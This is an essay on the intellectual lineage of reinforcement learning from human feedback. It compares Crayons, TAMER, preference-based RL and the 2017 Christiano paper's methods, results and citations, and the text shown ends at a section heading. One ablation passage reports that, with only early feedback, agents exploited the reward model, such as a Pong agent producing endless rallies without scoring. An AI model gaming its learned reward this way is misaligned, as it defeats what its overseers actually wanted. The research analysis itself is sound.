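# From interactive machine learning to deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: the intellectual lineage

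## Interactive machine learning, the 2017 paper and what counts as descent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers collect the judgments, fit a model that predicts them, and train the system to behave in ways that the model rates highly. The form now in general use goes back to a 2017 paper by researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. By then, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design systems to suit them, had spent more than a decade building software that people without technical training could teach by correcting it. They called this practice interactive machine learning (IML).

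The two bodies of work are broadly similar in that a person watches what a learning system does and responds, and the system changes. Whether the later work descends from the earlier is less clear. That depends partly on the historical record and partly on how one defines HCI and descent.

### A session with Crayons

Suppose a designer in 2003 wanted a program that follows a hand in front of a camera. She would need a classifier, a function that labels each pixel as skin or something else. Writing one required a good deal of image processing and machine learning, and adjusting it could take weeks or months. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University built a tool called Crayons to spare designers this work, and *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) walks through a session with it.

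The designer loads some photographs and creates two "crayons", Skin and Background. She paints a few strokes of each over the first photograph. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and shows its prediction for every pixel as a semi-transparent tint over the photograph, so she can see its mistakes. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labels too much of the picture as background, so she paints skin over the parts of the hand it missed. The next version finds most of the hand but labels some of the background as skin. She paints again, and the third version is good enough for her to move on to another photograph. Fails and Olsen call this a "paint, view, correct" loop.

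The loop only works if the designer does not have to wait. Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds, which ruled out neural networks because they took far too long to train. They chose decision trees, which sort pixels by a series of threshold tests on measured features (about 175 per pixel). To save time, the program looked for each threshold only in the middle fifth of a feature's values. Fails and Olsen accepted some loss of learning ability because fast training let the designer see and correct mistakes immediately.

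Fails and Olsen tested the tool on five people after brief training, using four problems that the two researchers had already solved by ordinary programming. Each person worked until the classifier agreed with a hand-labelled answer on 98% of pixels. This took an average of 39 seconds for finding a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, and nobody needed more than 7 minutes. The sample was tiny, as Fails and Olsen say, and nobody in the test programmed a classifier by hand for comparison. People who painted a little between checks of the classifier's output finished sooner than people who painted a lot. The person and the classifier were adapting to each other, and HCI researchers later took up this two-way adjustment as a subject in its own right.

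IML is machine learning in which a person repeatedly gives input, sees the updated model's behaviour and responds to it. Some researchers define it more narrowly. Bradley Knox, who taught a course on the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes in *Interactive Machine Learning* that the person must also give input deliberately, as a teacher. That would exclude a shopper whose purchases happen to train a recommendation engine.

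The phrase "interactive machine learning" is slightly older than Crayons. Fails and Olsen used it as the title of a companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), and *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits them with bringing the term into HCI. But Ware, Frank and colleagues, at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, had already used it in the title of a working paper in 2000. Their journal version appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2001, so the term reached HCI readers two years before Crayons. The Waikato researchers meant something a little different by it. According to Ware's documentation of their tool, *userClassifier*, the user draws polygons around groups of points on a scatter plot of the data, and each polygon becomes a branching point in a decision tree. A learning algorithm can take over parts of the tree,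 but the user can also build the whole classifier without one. In Crayons the algorithm always builds the classifier, using examples and corrections from the user, which is much closer to what the term usually means today.

### The 2017 paper

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, that acts over time. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Usually a programmer writes the function that computes the reward. For a video game, the function can use the score. For a task like tidying a table, or doing a backflip that looks right, it is hard to say what the function should be. In such cases the reward can come from a reward model, which is a learned function that predicts how a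 person would evaluate the agent's behaviour.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which clip was better. They fitted a neural network, the reward model, to the answers and used it to train the agent while people continued to compare new clips. With 700 comparisons per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents that learned from the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere later applied the method to language models, with people comparing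 pieces of text instead of clips and the reward model scoring text. OpenAI used this kind of training, known as RLHF, for ChatGPT, and it became a standard part of making chat assistants.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had explored the basic approach before, and they named scale as their own contribution. The dispute is over which earlier work their method descends from.

### Four places the method could have come from

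The HCI work on IML is one candidate. After Crayons, it spread to other kinds of material. Rebecca Fiebrink, Perry Cook and Dan Trueman, for instance, built the Wekinator, which lets a musician pair gestures with sounds, play the resulting instrument and retrain it if it plays badly. Researchers in this line published mainly at CHI, the largest HCI conference; UIST, on user interface software; and IUI, on intelligent user interfaces. Users of their systems mostly trained classifiers or similar tools, rather than agents that must choose a long sequence of actions, each affecting the next.

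Research on learning from human reward, also called interactive reinforcement learning, focused on agents. A person watches an agent act and signals approval or disapproval, much as one trains a dog, and some of the early work trained robotic and simulated dogs. Charles Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent that learned from the users of a text-based virtual world. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a simulated cook to bake a cake. At the University of Texas at Austin, Knox and his doctoral supervisor Peter Stone developed TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's signals and acts on the predictions. They presented it first in *TAMER* (2008), at a conference on development and learning, and more fully in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), at a conference on knowledge capture.

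Interactive evolution builds on evolutionary search, in which a program generates many candidate designs, keeps the best and varies them to make the next generation. Normally a formula, called the fitness function, decides which are best. In interactive evolution a person decides, which suits things like pictures, where no formula for quality exists. Hideyuki Takagi surveyed the field in 2001 in the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IEEE*. Some of the work also reached HCI. At CHI in 2008, Jimmy Secretan and colleagues presented Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures together.

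The remaining candidate is preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), in which the agent learns from judgments that one behaviour is better than another and receives no numerical reward. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on it near Paris, Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth in Darmstadt, and Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University. They were machine learning researchers and published mostly at that field's conferences, such as ECML PKDD, ICML and NeurIPS (then called NIPS), where the 2017 paper also appeared. At first sight PbRL is the strongest candidate, because Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two of Akrour's papers.

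### Where HCI stops

TAMER is hard to place in this lineage. Knox and Stone were reinforcement learning researchers, and their 2009 paper reads like work from that field. Its discussion of earlier work covers agents that learn from advice, demonstrations and reward, but not Crayons or related systems. Their *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

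By 2013 Knox had moved to the MIT Media Lab, and this line of work went on to appear in at least three venues. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), presented at IUI, reported three user studies with TAMER-based agents and listed "interactive machine learning" and "end-user programming" among its keywords. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013), with Breazeal as a co-author, demonstrated the system at the same conference. Crayons is the first example of IML in Knox's course slides. Knox and Stone's later article on this strand of the research, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), combined material from IUI and a robotics conference and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

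This matters because the 2017 paper discusses TAMER by name. If TAMER counts as HCI, the paper's researchers were plainly aware of HCI work that also learned a reward function from human feedback, whereas if it counts as reinforcement learning, the same passage is evidence that one machine learning group was reading another. No further fact about the 2017 paper could settle which description is right, because the two don't differ about what happened.

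Knox and Stone designed TAMER in 2008 and took up the IML label several years later. Their use of the label in 2013 shows which field they identified with by then, but it is poor evidence that tools like Crayons had shaped TAMER's design.

It seems best to ask the question separately for two senses of "the HCI tradition". The narrow sense covers IML research within HCI, published mainly at venues such as CHI, UIST and IUI and mostly about end users who train classifiers or similar tools. The broad sense also includes learning from human reward and interactive evolution, but neither sense includes PbRL.

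The broad sense has precedent in the literature. Fails and Olsen wrote in 2003 that Takagi's survey belonged to work that had "dipped into interactive machine learning", and Amershi and colleagues used studies of human reward as examples of IML. But a "yes" is also easier to justify in the broad sense, because it could rest entirely on the work of computer scientists who trained agents and had little to do with interface design. Someone who hears that RLHF came out of HCI will probably picture something closer to the narrow sense.

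### Four things "lineage" can mean

Even with the boundary fixed, people can misunderstand each other about descent, because the word covers at least four relations between an earlier piece of work and a later one.

Resemblance is the easiest to find, but it is weak evidence of anything else. Two methods resemble each other if they share parts or a structure, which one can check by comparing them. By the plain definition of IML given above, the 2017 experiments were arguably IML, because people judged clips, the agent changed, and people then judged clips of the changed agent. This would be true even if Christiano and colleagues had never heard of the field.

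Citation, which is a matter of record, and resemblance can each occur without the other. Fails and Olsen's CHI paper closely resembles the Waikato work by Ware and colleagues. Both let non-experts make classifiers in a visual tool, both used decision trees, and both called the activity interactive machine learning. Yet none of the CHI paper's 33 references is to Ware and colleagues. The paper does cite Takagi's survey, which it resembles only slightly. Crayons, the tool in the CHI paper, doesn't breed candidates or offer rival ones to choose from. The two papers have no author in common, and it is hard to believe that the survey changed the tool's design. The citation acknowledges related work, and is a very clear case of citation without the other three relations.

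Ideas also spread through personal contact, such as when a supervisor works with a student, a colleague changes employers, or strangers meet at a workshop. This contact may leave no trace in a bibliography. Fails and Olsen may therefore have come across the phrase even though their CHI paper does not cite Ware and colleagues or give any other sign of it. Equally, sitting on the same panel does not prove that two researchers took ideas from each other.

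Counterfactual dependence is the strongest of the four relations and the hardest to establish. It holds if, without the earlier work, the later work would not have happened, or would have come later or in another form. Transmission does not guarantee it. A student may learn a technique from her supervisor that she would otherwise have found in a textbook a month later. The supervisor was her source, but her thesis would have been much the same without him. Evidence about dependence has to come from outside the two works, above all from whether other people reached the same method independently.

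The clause about "another form" is more useful if it covers only the parts that made the method work, since almost any influence changes something, even if only a footnote. Dependence also does not reliably pass down a chain. Suppose that Crayons had led Knox and Stone to a better way of displaying the agent to its trainer, and that TAMER had led Christiano and colleagues to learn a reward function. Each work would depend on the one before it, but the 2017 reward model might still not depend on Crayons.

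## The methods compared part by part

TAMER and the 2017 method both fit a function to a person's judgments and use its predictions to guide an agent. This similarity is the main reason to think the 2017 method descends from TAMER. But the functions predict different things, and the agents use them differently. The PbRL methods are closer to the 2017 algorithm, but several of their tests used a computer program in place of a person.

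### TAMER

A TAMER trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove, and the agent receives each press as a positive or negative number. Knox and Stone assumed that these signals follow some function H, which assigns a number to every pair of state (a description of the agent's situation) and action. The agent tries to learn H.

The agent learns to predict the trainer's signal by regression, which means fitting a function to numerical examples. In both of the 2009 experiments, the function was a weighted sum of features of the state and action. After each key press, the agent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in its prediction. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because she may have looked away or stopped training because she is satisfied.

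People also respond late. In a fast task, the agent may have taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key, so Knox and Stone spread each signal over recent steps according to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. In their Mountain Car task, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, less than the shortest assumed delay. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program combines the features of these steps in those proportions, predicts a signal from the result and corrects the weights as before.

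The agent predicts the trainer's signal for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent values an action by all the reward that follows it, and has to work out which of its past actions led to a delayed reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer already considers an action's later consequences when she gives her signal. A trainer who plays Tetris, for example, can see that a badly placed piece will cause trouble ten pieces later and disapprove of it at once. If so, learning from her signals is an ordinary prediction problem.

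Always taking the action with the highest predicted signal would normally be risky, because an agent that never experiments can miss better actions. Knox and Stone found that the trainer usually prevents this. If she keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted signal eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one. They conceded that this doesn't work when there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

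Nine people trained agents to play Tetris for the 2009 paper, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car. Knox and Stone told them nothing about the features or the learning algorithm. Tetris trainers from outside computer science heard instructions read aloud, which allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real session.

The Tetris trainers had two practice runs. In the run that counted, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game, up from the average of just over 50 that Knox and Stone had reported in 2008. Knox and Stone also cited a reinforcement learning program that peaked at about 50 lines after 120 games. Programs that searched directly for a good policy eventually did far better. One reached an average of 586,103 lines, but it took 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end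 of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent's play any further.

In Mountain Car, agents with human trainers did better over the first five episodes than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better. So eight years before the 2017 paper, people who knew nothing about machine learning could train a model of their own approval within minutes. The setting made this easier, because the model was linear, Knox and Stone had chosen its features, and an agent could learn to behave acceptably in these tasks after very little experience. Christiano and colleagues made a similar point when explaining how their work differed from TAMER.

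### Learning from comparisons

The PbRL researchers started from a different problem. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, were interested in swarms of small robots. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do, so she can neither write a reward function for a robot nor demonstrate the right behaviour. But she can often tell which of two attempts went better.

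In their method, a robot completes a run with one policy, and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The program describes each run by the kinds of sensor and motor readings in it and the share of time the robot spent in each. It then looks for weights for these kinds of readings that give higher total scores to the runs the expert preferred. With this scoring function, the robot can try out many new policies without asking the expert about each one. The program chooses which policy to show her next by adding each policy's estimated score to a bonus for being unlike the runs she has already seen.

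Akrour and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator and replaced the expert with a rule. In a maze, for example, the rule preferred the run that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot first reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations. A version that used the rule's preferences directly, without learning a scoring function, needed 140. This is good evidence that learning a scoring function reduces the number of questions needed, but little evidence of how well a person would have answered them.

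Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, asked the expert only whether each new run was better than the best so far. They also found a better way to choose which run to show. Many different sets of weights usually fit the expert's answers so far, and each set gives a score to the new run and to the current best. The expected utility of showing the new run is the average, over all the sets, of the higher of these two scores. It is high for a run that has a fair chance of being much better than the current best. The exact average took too much computation, so they approximated it with two representative sets of weights, one for each answer the expert could give.

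The experiments used Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment in which the agent chose drug doses over twelve months. A formula again stood in for the expert, and in the cancer task it ranked runs higher if they ended with a smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. The agent needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that learned from an expert's demonstration.

Akrour and colleagues drew on two earlier pieces of work for their method of choosing what to show next. One was a study of online recommendation by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier. The other was a system by Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh that helps a person find a good visual rendering by ranking candidate images. This system could have suited an HCI conference, but Brochu and his co-authors published at NeurIPS, and Akrour and colleagues discussed their statistical methods.

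Other papers in this line of work do involve people. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described a controller that a human expert trains by stating preferences, and they evaluated it in simulation and on a physical e-puck, a small wheeled robot. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) had the computer present two solutions, ask the expert which is better, update its estimate of what the expert wants and search for the next solution to show. They also allowed for the user's limited competence when estimating her preferences, which is hardly necessary when a formula gives the answers and is always correct. They reported needing only a handful of interactions.

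In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced complete runs with short ones in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Both runs in a pair start from the same state, and the expert says which is closer to the behaviour she wants. In most of the tests each run lasted ten or twenty steps. Bicycle-balancing runs lasted 300, but the simulator's steps were so small that this was only a few seconds of riding. Wilson and colleagues argued that short runs are easier to judge. They also pointed out that Akrour's 2011 method needs long runs, because it scores a run by the share of time spent in different conditions, and a few seconds of behaviour are too few to estimate those shares well.

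Wilson and colleagues' program tries to infer the expert's target policy. It assumes that, of two runs, she will probably prefer the one closer to what that policy would have done, and that she makes more mistakes when the two are nearly equally close. From her answers it computes a probability distribution over possible target policies. To find a useful question, the program can draw two policies from this distribution and run both from the same state. If they behave differently enough, it shows the two runs to the expert. Wilson and colleagues adapted this method from query by committee, a 1992 technique for training classifiers by asking about the examples on which candidate classifiers disagree. They also tried a slower method that estimates how much each possible question would change the distribution.

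On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the slower method worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing questions carefully made little difference on the bicycle or the simulated acrobat. Here too the expert was a program, with access to a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand. Wilson and colleagues argued for short and clearly different runs partly for usability, a typical HCI concern, but their experiments had no human users.

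### The 2017 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues said they followed the basic approach of Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. One of the differences they listed is slightly inaccurate. They said Akrour's papers could assume that reward is a linear function of hand-coded features. The 2012 function was linear, but Akrour and colleagues had the program derive its features from the robot's own sensor and motor readings, and stressed that this required no knowledge of the task. Christiano and colleagues were right about the larger differences. The 2017 agents learned to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and to play Atari games from pixels, using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model.

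Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program selects pairs of trajectory segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person as video clips. A trajectory segment is a short run of observations and actions.
3. A second program refits the reward model to the answers.

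These processes run asynchronously, which matters because an Atari agent needs thousands of hours of play and people can watch only a small fraction of it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest.

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. The person could choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded every "can't tell". Unlike Wilson's pairs, the two clips usually began from different states, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the environment to any state. One clip might therefore start with the robot already in a bad position.

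The reward model gives a number to each step, but the person only says which clip is better. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

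P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's answers as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if she prefers the first clip and 1.31 if she prefers the second, so the second answer changes the model's rewards more. A tie gives the average of the two losses. The program adds up the losses over all comparisons and changes the network's weights to reduce the total.

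People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This barely changes the probability in the example, which goes from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The assumption matters much more when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and one mistake can outweigh dozens of correct answers. Under the 10% assumption, the loss is about 3.

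Christiano and colleagues normally trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict her answer, and sent her the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This resembles Wilson's use of disagreement between policies, although Christiano and colleagues compared it to a 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues. They called their selection method a crude approximation to asking the most informative question.

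A TAMER trainer's signal is supposed to cover an action's long-term effects, so the agent can simply take the action with the highest predicted signal. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead told raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and, for Atari, not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Reinforcement learning then worked out which actions lead to good clips later. TAMER also needs a model of human reaction times to decide which action a key press refers to, which the 2017 method doesn't need because each answer refers to a recorded clip. Its reward model adds up predicted rewards over the clip, weighting every step equally, and learns from many comparisons which moments matter.

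### Results and ablations

Contractors gave most of the human feedback. They received a short description of each task and averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so a full experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues also ran every task with a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On the simulated robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons each, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. The exception was the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers were more useful, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright. This evidence is limited because each human result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of five. For two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the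 feedback because time was short.

On most Atari games, training on the 5,500 human answers worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. The results were often similar to those from 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the gap arose because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other or worked at uneven rates. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, which may be why the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true reward. The game gives points for passing cars, which an untrained agent almost never does by accident, but raters also favoured clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing one.

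These tests already had a reward function, so they didn't strictly need human answers. The backflip that a one-legged robot called Hopper learned from 900 comparisons was a better test of the method's purpose. A second robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. But the researchers gave all the feedback for these three behaviours. The contractors gave useful answers when someone else had spelled out the goal, but the experiments didn't test whether outsiders could train an agent to do something new that they wanted.

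Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time (ablation). They used synthetic answers throughout, so the results concern the algorithm more than the people.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the early clips did not show, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Pursuing high predicted reward then leads the agent to behave in ways that nobody wanted. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

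Choosing questions by disagreement made surprisingly little difference in the 2017 work, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Active querying therefore evidently does not explain those agents' success. Wilson's method of choosing questions also gave uneven results, but it did no serious harm.

On the robotics tasks, clips worked much better than single frames. With longer clips, the model learned more from each comparison but less from each frame. Raters needed some time just to understand what they were looking at, and past a certain clip length, their rating time grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range. Partly because of this, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments did, using less than ten times as much human time.

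The last test replaced comparisons with scores, so the reward model learned to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of which clip was better. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The scores came from the environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are better at comparing than at scoring. Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. That is plausible, but they reported no experiment on it.

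### Where the parts came from

The table gives the earliest source found for each component of the 2017 method. Some of these sources have little to do with agents, so the table also gives the first use with agents where it differs. One entry needs explanation because *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), by Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues, also brought preferences into reinforcement learning, in the same year and at the same conference as Akrour's first paper. Their program ranked the actions available in a state by trying them out. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that this relied on a known reward function and involved no exchange with an expert.

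| Component | Earliest source found | Tradition | Difference from the 2017 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Knox and Stone, 2008 | Learning from human reward | Predicts approval of an action, consequences included |
| Pairwise comparison | Bradley and Terry, 1952; with agents, Akrour and colleagues and *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, both 2011 | Statistics; PbRL | Akrour's expert ranks complete runs; Cheng's program ranks actions |
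| Short clips | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | PbRL | Both runs start from the same state |
| Active queries | Query by committee, 1992; with agents, Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Machine learning; PbRL | The 1992 technique trains classifiers |
| Feedback during training | Interactive evolution, which Takagi surveyed in 2001 | Interactive evolution | The person's choices directly select the next generation |
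| Non-expert raters | Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000 | IML, later in an HCI journal | Users build a classifier themselves |

These are the earliest sources found, and older ones may well exist. The first row depends especially on how "reward model" is defined. If a model that predicts how someone will judge an image counts, then Brochu's rendering system, from about the same time as TAMER, has an equal claim to being the earliest.

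On this evidence, each of the six parts could have come from outside HCI in the narrow sense. The last two rows come closest to being exceptions. Designing for people without technical training was the purpose of Crayons, but TAMER also had non-programmers as trainers, and Christiano and colleagues knew that work. Feedback during training is more interesting because it is close to the definition of IML and because the ablations show that the 2017 method needed it. Yet Akrour's robots also learned in a loop, with a new question after each answer. Any method that uses its current model to choose questions has to work this way, since the questions cannot be written in advance.

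The broad sense of HCI has a stronger claim, because it includes TAMER and therefore the first row. But the idea in that row could also have come from PbRL, since Akrour's 2011 scoring function is also a learned model of what an expert values. Akrour and colleagues traced that function to techniques for learning to rank and to energy-based learning, a way of training models to score possible answers. Someone who had read only the PbRL papers could have put together the core of the 2017 algorithm, but would have had less reason to believe that ordinary people could operate it.

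The 2017 system also lacks some of the control that made Crayons distinctive, which let the designer choose what to correct and decide when the classifier was good enough. In the 2017 experiments, an algorithm chose the clips, and several contractors might work on the same agent. They judged the clips against somebody else's goal, following written criteria such as preferring the Hopper whose centre moved further right and breaking ties by height. The researchers who trained the backflip were much closer to Crayons' designer, since they had a behaviour in mind and could judge for themselves whether the agent had learned it.

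Other similarities could have arisen independently. People using Crayons finished sooner if they painted a little at a time between checks, and the 2017 agents learned better if comparisons arrived throughout training. Early feedback can't cover mistakes that the system has yet to make. Anyone who trains a system from human judgments is likely to run into this problem, and asking for more feedback along the way is an obvious response. The reward model could also have arisen independently. A simulator produces experience much faster than a person can judge it, so a researcher who wants a person to guide millions of actions needs something that can extrapolate from a few thousand answers.

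The source of an idea can be uncertain even when two papers closely resemble each other and the later one cites the earlier. At the end of their 2011 paper, Akrour and colleagues suggested that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a run more than the whole run. A year later, Wilson and colleagues cited that paper and asked their expert about fragments. They may have taken up the suggestion, but the reasons they gave were that short runs are easier to judge and that Akrour's method could not use them, and they could have thought of both without it.

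## What the 2017 paper cites and what its sources cite

Christiano and colleagues put their paper on arXiv in June 2017. A version with a shorter discussion of earlier work appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings that December. The arXiv version, last revised in February 2023, has 45 references. None is later than 2017, so the list probably still reflects what the group cited at the time.

### Sorting the references

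The table sorts the references by the kind of work each one describes, regardless of where it appeared, and counts each one once. Work in which an agent learns from comparisons or rankings counts as PbRL, even if its title uses another term. Work that relies on ratings, costly queries or conversation has its own row because it fits neither the definition of PbRL nor that of learning from human reward. The third column counts the references that Christiano and colleagues cite when describing their method, rather than when introducing it, comparing it with earlier work or testing it.

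| Group | References | Cited in describing the method | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbRL | 8 | 2 | Basic approach and form of the questions |
| Learning from human reward | 5 | 0 | Contrast with the 2017 method |
| Learning from ratings, queries or conversation | 5 | 2 | Choosing which clips to show |
| Interactive evolution and design | 4 | 0 | Examples from outside reinforcement learning |
| Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation | 7 | 1 | Alternatives that need demonstrations |
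| Deep learning tools, algorithms and benchmarks | 9 | 2 | Building and testing the agents |
| Psychometrics and the theory of choice | 4 | 4 | Turning comparisons into rewards |
| AI safety | 3 | 0 | Motivation |

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, while imitation copies the demonstrations directly. Some placements are arguable. For example, one paper in the ratings row has "score-based inverse reinforcement learning" in its title and might also fit with the demonstrations. Moving it would not change the HCI counts.

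Only two of the 45 references come from CHI, UIST or IUI: Secretan and colleagues' Picbreeder paper (CHI 2008) and Knox and Stone's paper (IUI 2013). Neither is about end users training classifiers, though the IUI paper has "interactive machine learning" among its keywords. The HCI tradition in the narrow sense therefore accounts for one reference at most.

Eight of the cited works belong to the HCI tradition in the broad sense. These are the five on learning from human reward and three of the four in the evolution and design row (the fourth, on animation, uses statistical optimisation instead of evolution). PbRL also has eight. By count alone, the broad HCI tradition matters as much to the 2017 paper as PbRL, but this is hard to reconcile with how Christiano and colleagues use the two groups.

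The arXiv listing also links the paper to HCI by including human-computer interaction among its four subject areas. Submitters normally propose these areas, so the choice suggests that the group thought HCI researchers might want to read the paper. We can infer little from it about whether the group had been reading HCI research.

### What the references are for

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge Akrour and Wilson in their discussion of earlier work and return to both when describing their method. They call their setup very similar to Wilson's queries, and they cite Akrour's 2012 paper for a better way of choosing questions, which they left to future work. They also point out that Wilson's program generates behaviour from its single most probable estimate of the target policy and does no reinforcement learning, which suggests they read Wilson's paper closely.

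"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites most of the other PbRL papers only in a list of ten references illustrating a "long line of work" on learning from ratings or rankings. Three of the eight PbRL papers get nearly all the discussion, even though PbRL is the strongest candidate for the method's source.

The row for psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits and judgments, is the only one whose references all appear in the description of the method. Besides Bradley and Terry, it contains a book by Duncan Luce on individual choice, a 1957 paper by Roger Shepard on how people respond to similar stimuli, and Arpad Elo's book on rating chess players. Christiano and colleagues needed a formula for how likely a person is to prefer one clip to another, and they took it from statistics and mathematical psychology. They cite no HCI research at this point, although this is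 the part of the algorithm that deals most directly with people.

By contrast, Christiano and colleagues cite all four works on interactive evolution and design only in a single parenthesis, as examples of using human preferences to optimise something outside reinforcement learning. Picbreeder is one. The others are a 2006 paper by Machwe and Parmee that added machine learning to an evolutionary design program, a 2010 paper by Eric Brochu and colleagues on designing animations, and a 2016 paper by Sørensen, Olsen and Risi on breeding behaviours for the video game character Super Mario.

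The Super Mario paper is the closest in subject to the 2017 experiments, since it also dealt with the behaviour of a game character. But in plain interactive evolution a person has to judge every generation, and the reward model removes that burden. Picbreeder is less similar because pictures don't act. Like the 2017 method, it relies on the idea that people can pick out what they like without being able to specify it, but so does all of PbRL. Christiano and colleagues were probably being courteous to a neighbouring field, and the CHI citation is not good evidence that HCI shaped the algorithm.

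### TAMER and COACH in the two versions

The two versions of the paper differ in how they discuss learning from human reward. In the arXiv version, Christiano and colleagues discuss TAMER together with two other systems that learned from real people. One is COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues described in a 2017 paper on feedback that depends on how the agent currently behaves. The other, by Patrick Pilarski and colleagues, let a person train the controller of an artificial limb that responds to muscle signals.

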